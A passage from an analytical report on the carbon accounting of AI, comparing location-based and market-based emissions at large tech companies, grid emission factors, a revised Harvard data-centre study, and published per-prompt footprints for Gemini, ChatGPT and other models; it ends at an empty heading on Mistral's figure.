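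Readers need location-based figures to compare models or decide where to train the next one, because the market-based figures can be zero for all of them. Llama 3.1 405B took 21 times as many GPU-hours to train as the 8B model and caused 21 times the location-based emissions, but both have market-based emissions of zero. A training run ten times as large would also have zero market-based emissions if Meta bought enough clean power to match it.

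### The gap at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The same difference appears in the company-wide Scope 2 totals. Ernst & Young reviewed the figures for Google and Amazon. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, and Meta's row covers 2024.

| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 5.4 | 81% |
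| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 4.4 | 77% |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 5.8 | 83% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | About 4,400 | More than 99.9% |

*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 emissions across all three scopes at 21.7 million tonnes by the location-based method and 11.9 million after counting contracts and certificates. The difference grew from 7.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 9.8 million in 2025.

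The ratio of location-based to market-based emissions exaggerates differences between companies when the market-based total is close to zero. Meta's ratio is more than 800 times Google's, but its purchases removed 6.0 million tonnes from its market-based total, less than half of Google's 12.3 million. If Meta had left 1% of its location-based emissions uncovered, its ratio would have been about 100.

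A year earlier, in 2024, the ratios were much further apart, at 38 for Microsoft and 3.7 for Google (Le Goff, 2025, *Not greenwashing, but still…*). Dividing each company's location-based total by its electricity use gives 0.33 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft and 0.35 for Google. The grids they used therefore explain almost none of the difference in ratios, which came from their purchases.

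Microsoft had bought enough clean power to match all of its electricity use that year, partly through what it calls "spot" certificates, which are unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements, with delivery complete within two years. After Microsoft stopped using them, its market-based total rose more than tenfold in one year, from 259,090 to 2,707,428 tonnes, while its location-based total rose by 21%. The ratio of its location-based total to its market-based total fell from 38 to 4.4. Growing electricity use also added to the market-based total but can't account for a tenfold rise.

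This change also affects comparisons of the companies' emissions growth. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, compares Meta's increase for 2025 with 25% at Microsoft, 18% at Google and 16% at Amazon. Microsoft's emissions rose by 4.1 million tonnes, of which 2.4 million came from market-based Scope 2. Without that part, the increase would have been 10%. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* highlights the shift, reporting that Scope 2 rose from nearly 2% of its total emissions to 13%.

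Google's total location-based emissions rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025, while its market-based total fell. S&P Global (2026) puts the fall at 3%. The 2024 total in Le Goff's comparison would imply a fall of 8%, so Google has probably recalculated that figure since then. The 2% fall in operational emissions that Google announced also depends on the market-based method.

Most of the market-based emissions that remain at Google and Microsoft come from Asia, as their regional figures show, in millions of tonnes:

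| Region | Google, location-based | Google, market-based | Microsoft, location-based | Microsoft, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 6.27 | 0.001 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 2.54 | 0.62 |
| Asia (Google: Asia Pacific) | 2.25 | 1.88 | 3.14 | 2.05 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of Google's location-based total but 67% of its market-based total. S&P Global attributes the shortage of clean power there mainly to a lack of land for wind and solar farms in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, where Google has data centres. Microsoft's market-based emissions rose after it gave up spot certificates. Nearly three-quarters of the increase was in Asia, where those certificates had evidently been covering most of its electricity use. Its emissions barely changed in North America, where long-term contracts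 are easier to find.

The regional figures also help explain how Google and Microsoft could both announce 100% renewable electricity for 2025 and still report millions of tonnes of market-based Scope 2 emissions. Both companies divide their worldwide renewable electricity by their total consumption, so surplus purchases in one region can make up for a shortage in another. Scope 2 rules don't allow this, because a purchase must come from the same market as the consumption. The percentages also include renewable electricity already in the local grid mix. Amazon calculates its percentage in the same way.

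This explanation can be checked against Microsoft's figures. Microsoft matched 34.5 million of its 37.0 million megawatt-hours with renewable purchases, leaving 2.5 million unmatched. If the unmatched electricity had caused all 2.7 million tonnes of its market-based emissions, the emission factor would have been 1.09 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, higher than a typical coal plant's. Microsoft must therefore have applied ordinary grid factors to some of the electricity it describes as matched, most likely in places where it had too few local contracts.

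Le Goff considers the location-based figures more accurate. He accepts that the companies are following the rules, but argues that they present their best case to the public and leave less flattering figures in appendices. His criticism of the presentation is fair, since a reader who sees only Google's headline would not know that the emissions of the grids supplying it had risen by a third. But the market-based total, unlike the location-based one, shows how far each company's purchases cover its consumption in each market, and so reveals the shortage in Asia.

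### Market-based figures in Scope 3

The 2015 Guidance introduced the two methods for Scope 2, but large technology companies now also use market-based figures in Scope 3. *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains* (Mooldijk and Fraser, 2026), a discussion paper from the research group NewClimate Institute, documents the practice at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Mooldijk and Fraser call it "common malpractice" because they read the GHG Protocol as requiring location-based figures in Scope 3. But TCCP, an organisation that certifies companies' climate reporting, states in its help page *Use of market-based emissions for Scope 2 and/or Scope 3 reporting* that no guidance exists on the matter.

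Mooldijk and Fraser estimate that about half of a big technology company's emissions come from electricity in data centres and the other half from suppliers' manufacturing, mainly of semiconductors. Chip factories get most of their energy from electricity, so the choice of emission factor affects both halves.

Apple is the clearest example because it publishes both totals. Its manufacturing emissions for 2025 were 8.1 million tonnes counting suppliers' clean-power purchases and 32.3 million by the location-based method. Unbundled certificates made up 55% of the renewable electricity Apple claims for its suppliers, and power purchase agreements made up 39%. Most of the rest came from on-site generation and direct investments.

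The other companies apply the method in different places. When Google calculates emissions from capital goods, it uses its chip and server suppliers' market-based Scope 2 figures where valid ones are available. If the company in the 100 GWh example were a chipmaker that sold all its chips to Google, its electricity would add 4,500 tonnes to Google's Scope 3 instead of 40,000. ESG Dive reports that Google also buys certificates to cover part of its supply chain's electricity use.

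Microsoft reports two figures for downstream emissions from the use of its sold products, including those from the electricity that customers' devices consume. The total is 1.54 million tonnes under the GHG Protocol's rules and 0.83 million under Microsoft's own "management's criteria", which credit renewable electricity. Microsoft uses the lower figure to track progress towards its climate target.

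Meta also has its own criteria, which reduce its reported 2024 emissions from upstream leased assets from 24,950 to 731 tonnes. According to Mooldijk and Fraser, Meta reports using certificates for data centre construction and leased sites, but not for the factories that make its hardware.

Meta's totals suggest that the effect on its Scope 3 is larger than these categories imply. Its location-based and market-based totals for 2024 differ by 7.4 million tonnes. Scope 2 accounts for 6.0 million of that, so nearly all of the other 1.5 million must come from Scope 3. The categories for which Meta publishes both versions account for only about 0.1 million. Much of the rest probably belongs to Category 3, which covers fuel extraction and grid losses. Using the market-based method, Meta reports 8,428 tonnes in this category for 18.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity. Microsoft uses the same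 method and reports 1,075,000 tonnes for twice as much electricity in its 2025 financial year.

The companies give several reasons for using market-based figures in Scope 3. Microsoft uses only the market-based method for Category 3 because it tracks its climate target that way. Meta introduced its criteria to account for contracts and certificates in selected categories. Apple describes unbundled certificates as an interim solution, and since 2023 the share of certificates in its supply chain has fallen while the share of purchase agreements has grown.

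TCCP allows the method because more companies are using certificates to speed up clean-energy development in their suppliers' markets. It requires any company that does so to publish the location-based figure as well.

Mooldijk and Fraser accept a better argument for the practice. One company might help its suppliers sign long-term contracts for new wind farms, while another buys them the cheapest certificates available. Both would report the same location-based Scope 3 emissions, because a single contract hardly changes a national grid's average emission factor. Location-based figures alone therefore give a company little reason to choose the more demanding option. Mooldijk and Fraser would keep location-based figures as the main measure and add stricter market-based figures and separate indicators, such as the share of suppliers with long-term contracts.

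Publishing both totals, as Apple does, would answer much of the objection. Mooldijk and Fraser could find no location-based Scope 3 figures for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which limits what outsiders can calculate. Le Goff, for example, tried to correct Microsoft's 2024 footprint by replacing market-based Scope 2 emissions with the location-based figure, which raised the total from 15.5 to 25.2 million tonnes. But 15.1 million of those tonnes are Scope 3 emissions, some of which Microsoft had calculated with market-based figures. The full location-based total is therefore probably higher still.

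## Which grid emission factor should be used?

The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average emission factor of the local grid. That average depends on where the analyst draws the grid's borders, which hours and year the data cover, and whether it includes emissions from producing the fuel. Some analysts instead use marginal factors, which estimate how much emissions change when demand changes.

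### Region and time of day

*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a report by the German insurer Allianz, puts the average grid emission factor at 384 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 526 in China. The factor exceeds 600 in India, Indonesia and Malaysia, and is below 30 in Norway and Sweden. The operator of a data centre that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year would report 38,400 tonnes of CO2 using the US average and less than 3,000 using Sweden's.

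National averages hide large differences within a country. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, emission factors differ more than fivefold between US subregions. For two US data centres of this size, on grids with factors of 120 and 600 grams per kWh, regional factors would give 12,000 and 60,000 tonnes. The national average would give 38,400 tonnes for both, which is more than three times the regional figure for the first and 36% too low for the second. The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance prefers regional factors for this reason.

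A smaller region does not always give a more accurate factor, because grids trade electricity. If a region generates only hydropower but imports a third of its electricity from a neighbour that burns coal, the factor for its own generation is close to zero, but the factor for the electricity its customers use is above 300 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge et al., 2022) was an early study of these differences. According to Llopis-Garcia's summary of the main results, the choice of cloud region changed the emissions of one training job by a factor of 3.7, and the hour of the day changed them by up to 8%. Dodge and colleagues used marginal factors, so their results describe the emissions the job would add to the grid, not the figures a company would put in its inventory.

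Llopis-Garcia's later dataset covers more places, with grid factors for 210 countries and economies and 27 US subregions. His footprints for the same AI use also have a wider spread, differing ninefold between regions. The grid factors must differ by more than ninefold, because his footprints also include hardware, construction and training, which do not depend on where the model runs. The choice of region matters almost as much as the choice of model, since his footprints differ twelvefold between classes of model.

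Hourly factors matter most for work that runs only at certain times. For example, a grid with a lot of solar power might emit 200 grams per kilowatt-hour during the 12 hours of daylight and 400 at night. If it generates equal amounts in both periods, its yearly average is 300. With hourly data, a job that runs only at night has a factor of 400, a third higher than the yearly average. For a data centre with constant demand, both methods give an average of 300.

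The yearly and hourly-weighted factors can differ even for constant demand if the grid's output varies. If the same grid generates 60% of its electricity at night, its yearly average rises to 320 grams, but a data centre with constant demand still has an hourly-weighted factor of 300. The yearly factor would then overstate its emissions by 7%. A training run that lasts for weeks is similar, because it runs through all hours of the day whenever it starts.

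### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

The emission factor also explains most of the change between versions of a study of US data centres. *Nature Sustainability* published the final version in November 2026. It covers 403 hyperscale data centres from May 2024 to April 2025. Hyperscale data centres are the largest class and run cloud services and AI. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Hyperscale data centers’ energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers* (2026) calls the study one of the first facility-level estimates.

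No public list of these data centres exists, so Dominici and her co-authors compiled their own for *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026). They checked every site against satellite images and did not use the companies' sustainability reports.

A preprint of the study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, sets out the method in detail. The researchers first estimated each site's electricity use:

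yearly electricity = power capacity × 8,760 hours × average share of capacity in use

The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Nobody outside the companies knows how heavily they use each site, so the researchers tested usage rates from 48% to 70% of capacity. Their central value of 58% gives 82 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), about 1.8% of US electricity use. The full range is 68 to 99 TWh.

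They then matched each site to its balancing authority, the organisation that balances supply and demand in one part of the grid. They assumed that every power plant in that area supplies the data centres in proportion to its yearly output. A plant that generates 10% of the area's electricity therefore supplies 10% of the data centres' electricity and accounts for the resulting emissions. This links each data centre to particular power plants, but the total is the same as multiplying its electricity use by the area's average emission factor. The calculation leaves out power purchase agreements, as the location-based method requires.

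The published estimate for US data centers is 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Dominici compares this with Denmark's emissions. *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (Solis, 2026) reports an average carbon intensity of 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 10% below the US average of 348.

Earlier versions gave much higher figures. The first row below comes from an earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues. All three rows cover the same 403 sites and 12 months.

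| Version | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Intensity (g/kWh) | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft | 94 | 52 | About 560 | 52% above |
| June 2026 preprint | 82 | 45 | 545 | 48% above |
| Published study | 82 | 25.7 | 314 | 10% below |

Most of the fall from 52 to 45 million tonnes came from a lower estimate of electricity use, because the draft assumed the sites used 66.3% of their capacity and the later version assumed 58%. The rest came from newer data on power plants. In the preprint, replacing 2022 plant data with 2023 data lowers total emissions by about 3% but lowers the factor for PJM, the grid area that includes Virginia, by 9%. Old data can therefore distort the figure for a single site more than the national total. Even the newer data are a year behind the period the study covers.

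The second fall, from 45 to 25.7 million tonnes, must come from the emission factors, since the electricity estimate did not change. The fuel mix is also the same in both versions, with coal supplying about 15% of the electricity and natural gas 38%. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 430, so this mix should produce about 315 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the published figure. To reach 545 grams, the average fossil-fuel plant would have to emit as much as a coal plant.

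The most likely explanation is that the preprint used the wrong denominator. It labels its regional factors "combustion" intensities. The EPA's power-plant database includes both total output rates, which divide emissions by all the electricity generated, and combustion rates, which divide them only by the electricity from plants that burn fuel. Multiplying a combustion rate by all of a data centre's electricity treats its nuclear, wind and hydroelectric power as if it came from burning fuel.

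The correction reverses one of the study's main findings. In the preprint, about 90% of the data centres' electricity demand was in areas with dirtier power than the national average, but in the published version the share is about a quarter. According to Dominici, a unit of electricity in Wyoming still produces more than twice as much carbon as one in Oregon.

The published total has other uncertainties. It covers 403 of the 675 sites Guidi and colleagues identified, because they could not establish the size of the rest. They also could not separate AI from other computing. Their yearly averages leave out the effect of weather. Cooling takes more electricity on hot days, when the grid may be cleaner or dirtier than usual, so they could not tell whether hourly data would raise or lower the total.

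### Fuel extraction and power lines

The factors in the Harvard study cover only emissions from power plants. Extracting and transporting the fuel causes further emissions, and power lines lose some of the electricity. The emissions from both belong in Scope 3, Category 3 for the company that buys the electricity.

In the coal example in the first section, the data centre's 90 megawatt-hours account for 90 tonnes under Scope 2 and 15 under Scope 3. Of those 15 tonnes, 10 come from electricity lost in the wires and 5 from the mine. The emission factor is 1 tonne per megawatt-hour under the Scope 2 rule and 1.17 tonnes when the Scope 3 emissions are included.

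The upstream emissions of natural gas depend heavily on methane leaks. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 144 grams of methane per kilowatt-hour and emits about 400 grams of CO2. If another 1% of the gas leaks before reaching the plant, the 1.4 grams of leaked methane count as about 40 grams of CO2e. Each percentage point of leakage therefore adds about 10% to the plant's direct emissions.

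Transmission and distribution losses reach 10% to 15% in some markets, according to Allianz. At a 10% loss, power plants must generate 1.11 kilowatt-hours for every one that a customer receives. On a grid with an emission factor of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that adds 44 grams to each kilowatt-hour delivered, while a 15% loss adds 71 grams.

Whether the factor should include emissions from fuel supply depends on who is using it. Llopis-Garcia uses a life-cycle factor, which covers both fuel supply and power plants, for companies that buy AI services. Such a company reports the service under Scope 3, Category 1, which includes emissions back to raw material extraction. If the factor left out fuel supply, the company could not add those emissions under Category 3, because that category covers only the energy it buys for itself. A data-centre operator that used the same life-cycle factor would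 overstate its Scope 2 emissions, and would count fuel extraction twice if it also reported Category 3.

Published factors do not always make this difference obvious. The June preprint compared its results with a US average of 370 grams from Our World in Data, a research website whose figures include fuel supply. The 348 grams in the published study covers only power plants. Comparing a data centre's power-plant emissions with a life-cycle average makes the data centre look cleaner than it is.

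### Average and marginal factors

An average factor divides all of a grid's emissions by all of its electricity. A marginal factor measures the effect of a change:

marginal emission factor = change in emissions ÷ change in electricity use

The short-run marginal factor is based on which existing power plants would run more if demand rose, with the set of plants held fixed. The long-run marginal factor also includes changes to that set, because a lasting rise in demand can lead companies to build new plants or keep old ones open.

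These factors can give very different results for the same data centre. The hypothetical data centre from earlier sections uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and its emissions are 30,000 tonnes by the location-based method. But if gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supply all of its demand, the data centre increases total emissions by 40,000 tonnes in the short run.

The long-run result depends on how the electricity industry responds. If the new demand leads to wind farms that supply 70% of it, and gas plants supply the rest, the data centre adds 12,000 tonnes a year. If a utility instead postpones closing a coal plant, and coal and gas each supply half of the demand, the data centre adds 70,000 tonnes a year.

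Each factor suits a different question:

| Question | Suitable factor |
|---|---|
| What share of the grid's emissions should this data centre report for last year? | Average |
| Should a job that can wait run now or tonight? | Short-run marginal |
| Where should a company build a data centre that will run for decades? | Long-run marginal |

*Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) argues for the third factor because lasting changes in demand affect which power plants exist, and short-run factors leave this effect out. Wind and solar farms normally generate as much as the weather allows, so they can rarely produce more when demand rises. Short-run factors therefore mostly reflect fossil-fuel plants, even on a grid where utilities would meet lasting demand by building wind farms. The argument applies especially well to large data centres, since utilities often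 plan new power plants around them.

Average and long-run factors can also favour different sites. One region might have plenty of hydropower and an average factor of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, but no room for more dams, so gas plants at 400 grams meet all new demand. Another might have an average of 500 grams because of old coal plants, but a long-run factor of 150 because new demand leads mostly to wind farms. A company whose data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours would report 5,000 tonnes in the first region and 50,000 in the second, but the data centre would add 40,000 tonnes to total emissions in the first and 15,000 in the second. If the company chose its site to lower its reported emissions, it would choose the region where the data centre causes more emissions.

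The main weakness of long-run factors is that they come from models, which rely on forecasts of fuel prices, climate policy and how quickly companies can build power plants and transmission lines. Nobody can observe the grid as it would have been without the data centre, so an auditor cannot check the result against a meter. The gap between 12,000 and 70,000 tonnes in the example comes entirely from different assumptions about what utilities would do. A single factor may also be unsuitable for a very large site, because marginal factors describe small changes in demand. For a campus that uses as much power as a city, modelling the whole grid with and without the campus would be better.

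Another objection to marginal factors is that customers' inventories would not add up to the grid's actual emissions. If a grid supplies 1,000 gigawatt-hours at an average of 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it emits 300,000 tonnes. If all of its customers used a marginal factor of 0.4, their inventories would add up to 400,000 tonnes. Applying the marginal factor only to new customers would not solve this, because the grid needs less electricity when any customer switches off its servers, so there is no physical reason to treat only new customers' demand as marginal.

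This makes average factors better for inventories and marginal factors better for decisions. Guidi and colleagues likewise use averages to assign existing emissions, but recommend consequential methods for deciding where and when to run a new data centre. Their total therefore does not show how much US emissions would fall if the 403 data centres closed. Using consequential estimates to support claims about clean-power projects is more contested.

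### When a provider does not disclose where a model runs

To use any of these factors, an analyst has to know where the servers are. A company that rents a server in a named cloud region can look up the factor for that grid, but a company that pays for a chatbot usually cannot. As *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* explains, several data centres can serve the same model, and the provider may choose between them according to the user's location, latency and spare capacity. This makes it extremely difficult to trace the grid mix behind a single query. The query could also go to a data centre that generates its own power from gas, and no grid average covers that power.

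The emission factor for the customer's own grid is often the worst substitute for that of the grid supplying the servers. If a Swedish company's use of AI takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the Swedish factor gives less than 30 kilograms of CO2. If the servers are in the United States, the US average factor gives 384 kilograms, almost 13 times as much.

A provider's company-wide average, such as the 2024 location-based figures for Google and Microsoft in the previous section, is a better guide. These averages reflect where each company uses electricity, but they include offices and services other than AI. They could also be far too high or too low for a model that runs mostly in one region.

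Llopis-Garcia uses a fixed rule to match a model and region to an emission factor, including when the provider does not disclose the region. The dataset includes 143 public cloud regions, and his main example uses the world-average grid. Two customers with the same information get the same result, so neither can choose the cleanest plausible grid. The drawback is that customers' figures would not change if a provider moved its servers to a cleaner region without telling them.

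*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that customers first ask for the electricity used per token and the region that serves them. Providers could answer the second request by publishing the share of each model's electricity that came from each region over the year, without tracing every query. If 70% came from a grid with a factor of 350 grams and 30% from one with a factor of 50 grams, customers could use a weighted average of 260 grams.

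## How much do these choices change the footprints that studies publish?

Researchers outside an AI company have to assume many of the inputs to a footprint estimate, including the hardware, the amount of computing and the emission factor. Those assumptions can change the result greatly, as two estimates for one Google project show. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the project's emissions at 284 tonnes of CO2e. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimated them at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

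### How 284 tonnes became 3.2

The project was a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate model designs and keeps the best. Google's search tried 15,000 candidates and found the Evolved Transformer, a language model that needed less computing to train than its predecessor. Strubell and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts, knew from Google's paper how many training steps the search had taken. For the rest, they assumed Nvidia P100 GPUs, an average data centre and the average US grid. Patterson and colleagues mostly worked at Google and included the researchers who had run the search, so they could use the company's own records. Their inputs divide the difference as follows:

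| Correction | Estimate falls by a factor of | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 |
| The search trained a smaller model | 2.3 | 122 |
| Each training step processed an eighth as much text | 8 | 15.2 |
| Google's chips did more work per kilowatt-hour | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| The data centre's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| The local grid was almost identical to the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

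Most of the difference comes from a mistaken assumption about how the candidates were trained, not from carbon accounting. Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google had trained every candidate at full size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. To save time and money, Google had tested the candidates on a reduced task, with a smaller model and less text per step, and scaled up only the best designs. Google's chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of 4.7. The grid made almost no difference, because the original estimate used the US average of 433 grams per kilowatt-hour and the figure for Google's site in Georgia was 431. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* nevertheless attributes the whole 88-fold difference to Google's data centre, hardware and grid.

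Strubell and colleagues also calculated how long the search would take on Google's TPUs, the chips Google had actually used, and their figure of 32,623 hours was almost exactly right. But they found no public figure for the chips' power draw, so they gave no emissions estimate for TPUs. At the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues later measured, those hours in an average US data centre would have produced 4.6 tonnes of emissions.

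Patterson and colleagues add that the same search would have emitted 0.6 tonnes in Google's Iowa data centre, 476 times less than the original estimate. This result uses a different kind of emission factor, which deducts clean power that Google had bought on the same grid for the same hours. The deduction lowers Iowa's factor from 478 to 80 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without it, the search would have emitted about 3.6 tonnes there, slightly more than in Georgia.

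Some later papers cited the search's 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. This mistake was easy to make because the original paper's summary table lists the search under the heading "Training one model". Developers run a search once and can then train the resulting design many times. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that training the Evolved Transformer once emits 2.4 kilograms, so the figure in those later papers was too high by a factor of nearly 120,000. The 2.4 kilograms includes the deduction for clean power. The 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms without it, which would reduce the error to a factor of about 20,000.

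### One Gemini prompt, from 0.01 to 0.21 grams

Google measured the electricity use of its median Gemini prompt, so restating the prompt's footprint can show the effect of accounting choices alone. The rows below start with accelerator electricity and Google's market-based emission factor, then widen the boundary and change the factor. Each multiplier compares a row with the one above it, except in the two training rows, which are both compared with 0.093 grams.

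| Step | Calculation | Grams of CO2e | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only, market-based | 0.14 Wh × 94 g/kWh | 0.013 | |
| Add the rest of the servers, idle machines and building overhead | 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| Use the location-based factor instead | 0.24 Wh × 345 g/kWh | 0.083 | 3.7 |
| Add hardware | 0.010 g | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| Add training, low assumption | 1,210 tokens × 0.003 kg per million | 0.096 | 1.04 |
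| Add training, high assumption | 1,210 tokens × 0.1 kg per million | 0.21 | 2.3 |

The first four rows use figures from Elsworth and colleagues. The training rows are assumptions, because Google has published neither the length of the median prompt nor a training footprint. The 1,210 tokens (928 input and 282 output) are Llopis-Garcia's default for a short chat exchange. The low training figure is his value for a mid-sized model, which relies on Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.1. For the largest models he uses 0.013 kilograms per million tokens, which would bring the total to 0.11 grams. The high figure is the default in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. It would add only 0.04 grams to a 400-token exchange, so the result depends on the unknown prompt length as well as the unknown training emissions.

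The highest result is 16 times the lowest, even though the prompt used the same amount of electricity in each case. If the calculation started from Google's narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which covers only its most efficient sites, the highest result would be about 23 times the lowest.

The multipliers also depend on the order of the steps. Adding 0.010 grams for hardware raises the location-based figure by 12%, but it would raise the market-based figure by 44%.

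Google's paper reports its narrow carbon figure inconsistently, as 0.02 grams in a table and 0.01 grams in the text. The electricity part of the table's figure, 0.016 grams, matches the full 0.17 Wh used at the most efficient sites, not the 0.10 Wh for accelerators alone.

### Was Google right to publish only the market-based figure?

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, criticised Google for using market-based emissions and pointed out that the location-based factor is almost four times as high as the market-based one. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* makes the same criticism and gives the footprint per prompt as 0.09 grams with the location-based factor, compared with 0.03 grams with the market-based one.

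Mytton considers it reasonable for Google to use company-wide emissions, because the study covers data centres around the world. He would still have liked a location-based figure, which would show the local impact and inform the debate about clean-power purchases. Without one, he writes, critics can too easily accuse Google of hiding emissions.

His defence supports using a company-wide average but not choosing the market-based method, since the location-based factor of 345 grams is also an average across Google's data centres. Elsworth and colleagues do not explain why they left out the location-based result, but they published both emission factors, so outsiders could calculate the 0.09 grams. It is therefore fair to criticise Google for leaving readers to work out the less flattering result, but not for withholding the data.

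The choice of method also affects how much progress Google can report. The company says the median prompt's carbon footprint fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, while energy use fell 33-fold. The market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour over that year, but the location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345. With location-based factors, the footprint would have fallen about 35-fold. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports a 47-fold fall in the "energy cost" of a prompt, but that figure is the fall in market-based emissions from electricity.

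### Five published figures for one answer

Besides Google's, four figures for a single answer come up often in the debate. In his blog post, Sam Altman compared OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh to what an oven uses in a little over a second, but he did not name the model or give a query length.

| Figure | What it covers | Emission factor | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini prompt | Servers, idle machines and building overhead, plus hardware manufacture in the carbon figure | Market-based | Not published | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g |
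| Mistral AI, Le Chat reply | Life cycle without training | Location-based | 400 output, input not stated | 1.14 g |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | Not stated | No carbon figure | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues, short GPT-4o query | Servers and building overhead | Grid average | 100 input, 300 output | 0.42 Wh, about 0.15 g |
| Oviedo and colleagues, median query to a large model | Servers and building overhead | No carbon figure | 500 input, median of 300 output | 0.31 Wh |

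The GPT-4o figure comes from *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the energy use of 30 models from outside the companies. The 0.15 grams is the paper's energy estimate of 0.42 Wh multiplied by the 353 grams per kilowatt-hour it assumes for Microsoft's data centres. To estimate each model's energy use, the researchers multiply its response time by an assumed share of a server's power and by the PUE. They assume that a large model such as GPT-4o runs on a server with eight GPUs and handles eight requests at once. This gives roughly 0.65 kilowatts per request, so 0.42 Wh corresponds to about two seconds of computing.

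The number of simultaneous requests has a large effect on the energy estimate. Jegham and colleagues consider 4 to 16 realistic, because benchmarks with batches of that size respond about as quickly as the commercial services. If everything else stayed the same, that range would put the short query between 0.21 and 0.84 Wh. A server handling more requests at once also often answers each one more slowly while using less energy per answer. With a fixed batch size, the method would instead assign more energy to the slower answer.

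### What changes when the token counts match

Figures for queries of different lengths do not show which service is more efficient. To correct for this, Llopis-Garcia uses his own method to estimate the energy of a query with the same number of tokens as the query behind each published figure, then divides the published figure by his estimate. Where a company gives no token count, he tries both a short query and a typical chat exchange.

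| Published figure | Input and output tokens | Relative to his mid-sized model | Relative to his largest class of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues, 0.42 Wh | 100 and 300 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh | 500 and 300 | 3.9 | 1.05 |
| Google, 0.24 Wh | 100 and 300 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Google, 0.24 Wh | 928 and 282 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | 100 and 300 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
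| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | 928 and 282 | 3.4 | 0.93 |

The effect of matching the token counts depends on the length of Google's median prompt, which nobody outside Google can determine. If the prompt is short, matching nearly closes the gap between Google and Oviedo and colleagues. The published figures differ by 29%, but relative to a large model the two ratios are 1.1 and 1.05. If the prompt is closer to the typical chat exchange, the gap widens, and Google's service appears about 40% more efficient than the simulated one.

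The published figures from Jegham and colleagues and from Oviedo and colleagues differ by a factor of 1.4. Adjusting for query length raises the factor to 1.8, because the GPT-4o query has fewer input tokens.

Uncertainty about model size has a larger effect than either adjustment. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and Llopis-Garcia treats it as mid-sized because of its price. On that assumption, the estimate by Jegham and colleagues is 7.2 times his. If GPT-4o is instead one of the largest models, the ratio is 1.9.

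Llopis-Garcia's estimates are also probably too low for mid-sized models, because he uses the most efficient server settings that still produce each token within 50 milliseconds. Averaging over all the settings that meet this limit would raise the energy use of his mid-sized model by a factor of 2.9. The published figures would then be 0.84 to 2.5 times his estimate, instead of 2.4 to 7.2 times. But he added this alternative after making the comparison, so the better match does not confirm that averaging is right.

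Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when they share data. Llopis-Garcia takes his allowance for idle machines from Google's study, so his comparison with Google is not fully independent. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* relies on Google even more, because it derives its energy per token from Google's 0.24 Wh, assuming a prompt of about 500 tokens. Llopis-Garcia points out that it then multiplies by a PUE of 1.10, although Google's figure already includes building overhead. For the same chat exchange of 1,210 tokens, its defaults give 0.62 Wh, while his method gives 0.37 Wh for the largest models.

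### Why Mistral's figure remains so much higher

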